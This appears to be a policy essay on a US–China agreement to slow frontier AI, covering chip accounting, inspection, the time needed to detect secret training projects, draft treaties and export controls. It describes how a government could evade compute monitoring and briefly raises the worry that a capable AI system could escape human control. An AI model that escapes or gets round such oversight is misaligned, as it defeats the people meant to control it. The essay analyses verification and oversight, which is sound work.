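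Bessent did give one specific result, saying both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both governments kept the promise, it would not slow frontier AI, because it covers who gives an order and sets no limit on how capable the models can be.

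The Trump administration has set dates for some checks on American companies. On 3 December it met six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones limits how fast the companies develop AI. The auditors might still help with a later agreement, because Washington would need to know what American companies were doing before it could show Beijing.

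### What "the same conditions" could mean

In June 2026 Anthropic said a slowdown would be meaningful only if several leading labs in several countries slowed down under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had done so. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that these requirements cannot be met.

The number of labs and countries is probably the smallest obstacle. Nearly all the companies at or near the frontier are American or Chinese, so those two governments could bind most of them by law. It is much harder to agree on what "the same conditions" means when one country is seven months ahead.

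| What would be equal | What happens to a seven-month American lead | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| the date on which both stop | it stays the same until the pause ends | China |
| the level of capability at which both stop | it disappears as China reaches that level | America |
| the fraction of full speed | it stays at seven months of full-speed work, which takes China 14 months at half speed | China |
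| the compute that each lab may use for research | it probably shrinks, because American labs lose their advantage in compute | America |

Each of these rules treats both countries equally in one respect. A deal would probably have to combine them, or offer one side something else in return, such as lower tariffs. So the two countries could agree completely about the dangers of AI and still fail to negotiate a treaty.

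Amodei's second essay favours capability thresholds. Lifland doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls about when to block a model, because people know so little about how to assess the risks. This problem would be worse between rival countries. If American officials announced that a Chinese model had crossed a threshold, Chinese officials could produce tests on which it had not. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute companies use for AI research, which has the advantage that inspectors can count chips.

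### How checking would work

If the two countries agreed to cap the size of training runs and the share of their chips used for research, each government would start by declaring every advanced AI chip, with its serial number and location, every large data centre, and every planned training run above a certain size.

Inspectors would then compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records and visit some of the sites. They would not need to see every chip. If 1% of the chips on a list were missing, a check of 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. (The chance of missing them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%.)

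Random checks cannot find chips that a government has not declared. A few companies design and make nearly all American-designed chips, so their records would show roughly how many exist, but not where smuggled chips ended up. To count the chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, inspectors would need Chinese production records and probably access to the factories.

The next step is to look for undeclared data centres, mainly by their demand for power. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellite images could show its cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 10,000 would need 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory uses. A government could hide several sites of that size among ordinary industry and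 link them to train one model, although long distances between chips slow training.

Inspectors would also have to know what the *declared* chips were doing, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a record of a model's weights during training. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the results matched. This works for large training runs, but only if the chips' owner cannot tamper with the records. Today's commercial chips are poorly protected against anyone with physical access to them, and under a treaty, the government that might cheat would have the chips in its own buildings.

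Another method would limit the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model has usually required thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can answer customers' questions. But reinforcement learning, which now uses more than half of American companies' training compute, consists mostly of running the model, much as companies do to serve customers. A limit designed for the training methods of 2023 would therefore miss much of the training that matters now.

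In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six overlapping ways to check compliance, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

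Among the methods that depend on people, Amodei most emphasizes placing evaluators inside the companies, which he calls the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. This could work well inside America, where the evaluators would answer to American institutions. But an American evaluator with an employee's access to DeepSeek, or a Chinese one with such access to Anthropic, would be well placed to steal research ideas. Countries could use inspectors from neutral states, or let inspectors see only the records needed to check a rule, but either change would make them less likely to notice something unexpected.

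The Council on Foreign Relations article is right about the present, because neither government could confidently verify a slowdown today. Whether they could in a few years depends partly on how much they spend on the missing tools. Either government can start building them without trusting the other or slowing down.

### How soon inspectors must catch a cheat

A small amount of cheating may be harmless if inspectors find it before it changes who is ahead. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the research speed, which implies that speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. If that also holds for smaller projects, a secret lab with a quarter of its usual compute would work at about half its usual speed.

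Suppose both countries stop frontier research while America is seven months ahead, but China secretly continues with a fraction f of its leading lab's normal compute. The secret project would catch up after 7 ÷ √f months. If America wanted to restart while it was still three months ahead, inspectors would have to discover the project within 4 ÷ √f months.

| Hidden share of the leading Chinese lab's compute | Time until America is only three months ahead | Time until China draws level |
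|---|---|---|
| all of it | 4 months | 7 months |
| one quarter | 8 months | 14 months |
| one tenth | 13 months | 22 months |
| one hundredth | 40 months | 70 months |

In the earlier example, the leading Chinese lab has 31 of China's 100 units of compute. A tenth of that is about 3% of the national total. Inspectors who could account for 97% of China's chips would therefore have about a year to find the rest, if all the missing chips were in one secret project. Accounting for 97% would be demanding, but far easier than finding every chip. The secret project would probably go more slowly than in the table, because America would have stopped producing new models for it to copy.

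A milder slowdown is easier to police. If both countries agreed to work at half speed, a secret project with less than a quarter of the usual compute would be slower than the research they were allowed to do openly. But the secret project might still pursue something the agreement banned.

Inspectors would have much less time if AI sped up AI research. If it tripled the speed of the secret project, they would have under three months to find a project with a quarter of the compute. Yearly visits would be too infrequent, so inspectors would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously. A stolen American model would also let the project start level with America, so an agreement would have to protect model weights as well as count chips.

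This assumes that the main danger is losing the lead. Someone who fears that any sufficiently capable system could escape control would want inspectors to stop a secret project before it reached a dangerous level, even if it was still well behind the best American model. If that fear is right, America could not make up for detecting the project late by racing again.

### Three plans

The table compares three plans for bringing China into a slowdown. They differ in what America would do before it had China's answer.

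| Plan | What China would gain by joining | What happens if China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: companies in democracies pace themselves, chip controls stay, and governments seek agreement with China | less danger from American accidents, and some say in the rules | America slows down only as far as its lead allows |
| AI Futures Project: America pauses AI research first, then negotiates | an end to America's advance, with Chinese limits to be negotiated | America resumes as slowly as it can without losing, and tries to slow China |
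| Draft treaty: America and China lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence | a binding halt to American progress, and equal status as a founder | the plan fails in its intended form |

Amodei writes that his three steps need not happen in order, so governments could start talking to China before the democracies had agreed among themselves. His plan would leave America little worse off if China refused, but it also gives China little incentive to accept, since the chip controls would remain. Lifland notes that the second essay rarely mentions international coordination. That makes sense if a domestic slowdown of a year or two would make the risks very small, as Lifland thinks Amodei believes. But if reducing the risks would take many years of work, the part of Amodei's plan that involves China is both the most important and the least developed.

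Under the AI Futures plan, China would benefit from the American pause as soon as it started, without signing anything. Chinese negotiators might therefore keep talking while Chinese companies caught up, so the plan needs a deadline for the talks. If America wanted to restart with three months of its lead left, it could negotiate for four months if Chinese companies kept working at full speed, or eight if the lack of new American models halved their pace. Officials would probably struggle to settle the details of inspection in that time, but they could do some of that work before the pause, during the existing dialogue.

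America would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. This would be hard to judge, because a government bargaining hard can look much like one that doesn't intend to agree. American companies would also press for an early restart.

Lifland names the draft treaty as one deal that America might seek during such a pause. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They suggest monitoring training runs of more than 10²² operations and banning those above 10²⁴. Outside estimates suggest the upper limit is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 required in 2022, so nobody could train a new frontier model, though people could keep using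 existing ones.

Countries would move their AI chips into declared, monitored data centres. Anyone could keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, without monitoring. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but runs at perhaps 40% of that rate in real training. Sixteen would therefore take about five years to reach the upper limit.

But a cap on training compute gets looser as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result still halved every eight months, then after two years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes eight times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would find this research ban the hardest part to check, because a researcher can think of a better method with no more than a laptop. It would also severely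 restrict science, and the halt might last for decades.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Their plan includes incentives and sanctions to bring in holdouts, but such pressure would work much better on a small country than on China, which is supposed to help lead the coalition.

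Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes working through the United Nations instead. It calls for a General Assembly process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and for a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. America and China might accept inspectors from such a body more readily than each other's. But both would still have to let them in, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI outright.

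### Whether chip controls help or hinder a bargain

Chip controls are the most valuable restriction America could offer to relax. The Cairo Review traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that controlling computing power is a way to control AI. Verifying a slowdown relies on the same idea. People disagree about whether widening the American lead before talks would persuade Beijing to negotiate or convince it that there was nothing to discuss.

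Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for AI. A country that is losing ground may also want an agreement more than one that is catching up. The Shenzhen summit provides some support for this. On 16 November Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Three days later Xi gave Trump an exceptionally warm reception, and the two sides promised to cooperate more on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said it was very important for China to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

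So tighter controls did not make Beijing walk away. But it is unclear whether they made it any more willing to limit its own AI, because it accepted no limits. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule, and Beijing can restrict the rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a professor at a university in Beijing, described the American approach as managing risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. American policy gives him good reason to think so. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department, whose head leads the AI talks with China, wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council. Chinese officials might conclude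 that an agreement to slow down would keep them in second place.

Much depends on which country each government expects to gain ground over time. An agreement that froze the American lead at seven months would be a good deal for Chinese leaders if they believe that chip controls would otherwise stretch it to 12 or 24 months, as Anthropic claims, but they would do better to wait if they believe that Chinese chips will soon remove the disadvantage. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but he also says it has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because it is building its own. Chinese leaders may be more optimistic about their chips than he is.

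Advocates of the controls tend to forget that the same reasoning applies to Washington. If controls lengthened America's lead, Beijing would be more eager for a freeze, but Washington would be less so. Trump has already given the lead as a reason not to open up, and a longer one would hardly change his mind. Controls would help most if an American president wanted a deal for the sake of safety and was willing to trade the lead for it.

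For the controls to be useful in a bargain, America must also be prepared to relax them. Amodei presents them as a way to stay ahead, and some members of Congress want to ban the most advanced chips permanently. China would gain nothing by slowing down if it expected the same restrictions either way. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but conceded that China would then make its own.

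Export controls help verification by keeping China's stock of chips small, which leaves fewer for inspectors to account for. But they also encourage smuggling and Chinese production, and inspectors have the least reliable records for chips from those sources. A chip sold openly under an agreement could go to a declared data centre with monitoring equipment attached. America could therefore offer a limited number of chips in exchange for inspection, and stop deliveries if China blocked the inspectors. The extra chips would reduce America's lead, so it would need to keep sales small enough that the information gained from inspection justified the reduction.

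Such an offer would concern trade as much as safety, and both are already on the two leaders' agenda. They are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce ends on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).
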